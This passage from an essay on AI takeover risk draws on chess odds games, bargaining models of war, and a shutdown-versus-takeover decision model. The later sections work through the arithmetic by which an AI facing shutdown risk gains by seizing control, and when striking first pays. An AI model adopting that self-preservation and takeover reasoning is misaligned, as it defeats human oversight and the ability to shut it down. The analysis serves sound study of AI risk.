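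Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against strong club players and masters. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing at blitz speed on a home computer with up to 12 games at once. The players who beat it all had a move accuracy of at least 97%. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook.

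In March 2026 Leela's operators offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters failed before one, Jeffery Xiong, won 20 to 14. Even when Leela is down a queen, a human now needs to be nearly an international master to break even at blitz, and titotal would be unlikely to win a game.

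Humans did much better when they had time to think. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz and about 2300 in slow games. This is probably the result most likely to carry over to a real conflict, if any does. A weaker side with more resources should want to slow the conflict down and keep it simple, as titotal did by swapping pieces.

Humanity's nuclear weapons might also turn out to be like titotal's rook in the chess game, which was worth more than a bishop on paper but spent the opening stuck in a corner. By the time titotal got it out, the advantage had gone.

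Beyond that, the analogy is less reliable. Both chess players can see the whole board and know that they are playing, pawns don't change sides, and nobody invents a new piece mid-game. titotal accepts that most of these differences favour the smarter side, but points out that the gap in resources could also be far bigger than a queen. An AI that people catch early has no army, and intelligence won't help it much against a missile already heading for its servers. A reader replied that a clever AI wouldn't let itself be caught early, which returns to the dispute about recognition. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be, and Leela's results are a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that humanity has one.

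### The price of peace

Even a side that could win a war usually has reason not to start one, because war destroys things that both sides want and there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from this idea in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war to AIs roughly as powerful as a state.

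Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. If they fight, the AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and humans can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both sides would therefore do better with a deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 than with a war. These deals make up the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

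Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. The first is that they may disagree about who would win. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the subject with Barnett, imagined an AI that puts its chances of winning at 99% while humans put their own at 50%. With the same costs, the AI won't accept less than 0.89 and humans won't accept less than 0.4. These add up to 1.29, but there is only 1 to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this.

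His second reason is that power shifts. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will later rise from 0.7 to 0.95. It will then accept a share of no less than 0.85, which leaves humans at most 0.15. Humans can expect 0.2 by fighting now, so they fight. Both sides would do better if the AI took 0.7 and never asked for more, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger. This is called a commitment problem. In this model, the side that is growing weaker has a reason to attack whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here. Humans could ask for their share in advance, but it would have to be something that a much stronger AI couldn't take back.

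The third reason is that there may be no natural limit on the fighting. Human enemies often respect a border or spare each other's cities, partly because each has cities of its own. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have less to offer in return for it sparing theirs.

Goldstein suggests measuring AIs' abilities better, capping the growth of those abilities, and designing AIs that think more like people. A cap would directly address the second problem, because the expected growth makes humans want to fight early. He also suggests giving AIs citizenship or their own land. Land would create a border between AIs and humans, but it would also give AIs the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes.

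One commenter thought the whole approach misconceived, because nobody negotiates with an earthquake, and ants who worked out how to negotiate with humans would have solved very little of their problem. The earthquake comparison goes too far, since an AI that can plan a war can presumably understand an offer. But the ant comparison is right that the weaker side would get poor terms. If the AI is 99% sure to win and would lose only 0.001 of what is at stake by fighting, it won't accept a share smaller than 0.989. The model still allows peace, but it leaves humans with only about 1%.

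### Trade, and the threat of a successor

Barnett doesn't mind that 1%. He thinks that, by default, humans will receive less than 1% of the world's income while living very well. These could both be true, because if AI made the economy a thousand times bigger, 1% of it would be ten times everything that people earn today.

In his *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, Barnett predicted that misaligned AIs would mostly campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade. He doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He also thinks misalignment matters less than people suppose. Standard economic models treat strangers, companies and countries as having entirely different goals, and still don't predict constant war, because war costs more than trade. He says most people expect genetically engineered geniuses to trade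 with everyone else, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise of AIs.

Dung replied that a person who was powerful enough and cared nothing for anyone else probably *would* try to take control. Dai added that economists still don't agree on why wars happen, so their models deserve only limited deference. Dai also worried that after peace was made, humans who produced almost nothing but owned a lot would resemble landlords after a communist revolution, who usually fared badly.

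Another objection, from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is that people would train competing AIs. This weakens the hope that a powerful AI could safely ignore us, because even if humans may be no threat to it themselves, they can build something that is.

Reversing the positions in the bargaining example shows why this matters. Suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning today, but new rivals loyal to humans will cut that to 0.4. Once the rivals exist, humans will insist on a share of at least 0.5, leaving the AI at most 0.5, while it can expect 0.6 by attacking now. To keep the peace, humans would have to promise not to build the rivals, and it's hard to see how they could make that promise believable when AI companies can't even promise this to each other.

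Barnett answers that AIs won't form a united side to attack humanity, and that legal rights would give them less reason to form one. Legal rights might well help, but AIs don't have to be united to be dangerous. One of his critics notes that Spain conquered much of the New World while squabbling with England. Barnett replies that colonial wars were between societies with separate legal systems, whereas AIs will develop inside ours. That difference matters while AIs are weak enough to need the courts. But once they own nearly everything, it is unclear who would enforce the law against them, and Barnett's peaceful future depends on somebody still doing so.

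### The game of trust

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a much gloomier result than Barnett. In its model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in every time step while it is running, and values each step's reward at 99% of the one before. Humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperating is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Taking over sacrifices some reward at the start but removes the risk of shutdown for ever, so it is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the reward sacrificed. The AI should therefore attack unless doing so sacrifices more than about 49 steps of reward. If the AI values each step at 90% of the last and faces a 10% chance of shutdown, that threshold falls to about 3.7.

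Saklakov then models this as a game. Humans either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Both sides do well if humans trust the AI and it cooperates. If humans trust an AI that fights, they lose everything. If they pre-empt an AI that would have cooperated, they lose its help and it gets nothing. Saklakov concludes that if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, no stable peace is possible, because humans will expect it to attack and try to shut it down first.

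Much of this comes from the model's assumptions. Takeover always succeeds in the model. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, and attacking meant giving up one step of reward, an AI with these numbers should attack only if its chance of success was above about 52%. The AI also never grows stronger, so it gains nothing by waiting, whereas a real one might wait for years. Finally, the model has only one AI and one human authority, and they cannot bargain.

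The most important assumption is that even a "trusted" AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. If humans could bind themselves never to shut it down, cooperating would be worth 100 to the AI and taking over at most 99, so it would have no reason to attack. Saklakov's inevitable war is largely another commitment problem, this time because humans can't make a believable promise.

Such a promise would be a terrible idea with an AI that might be misaligned, and it might not work. In the model, the AI gains only safety by winning. But if it loses one step of reward by attacking, and owning the world's resources is worth more than two steps, it attacks even people who would never have switched it off.
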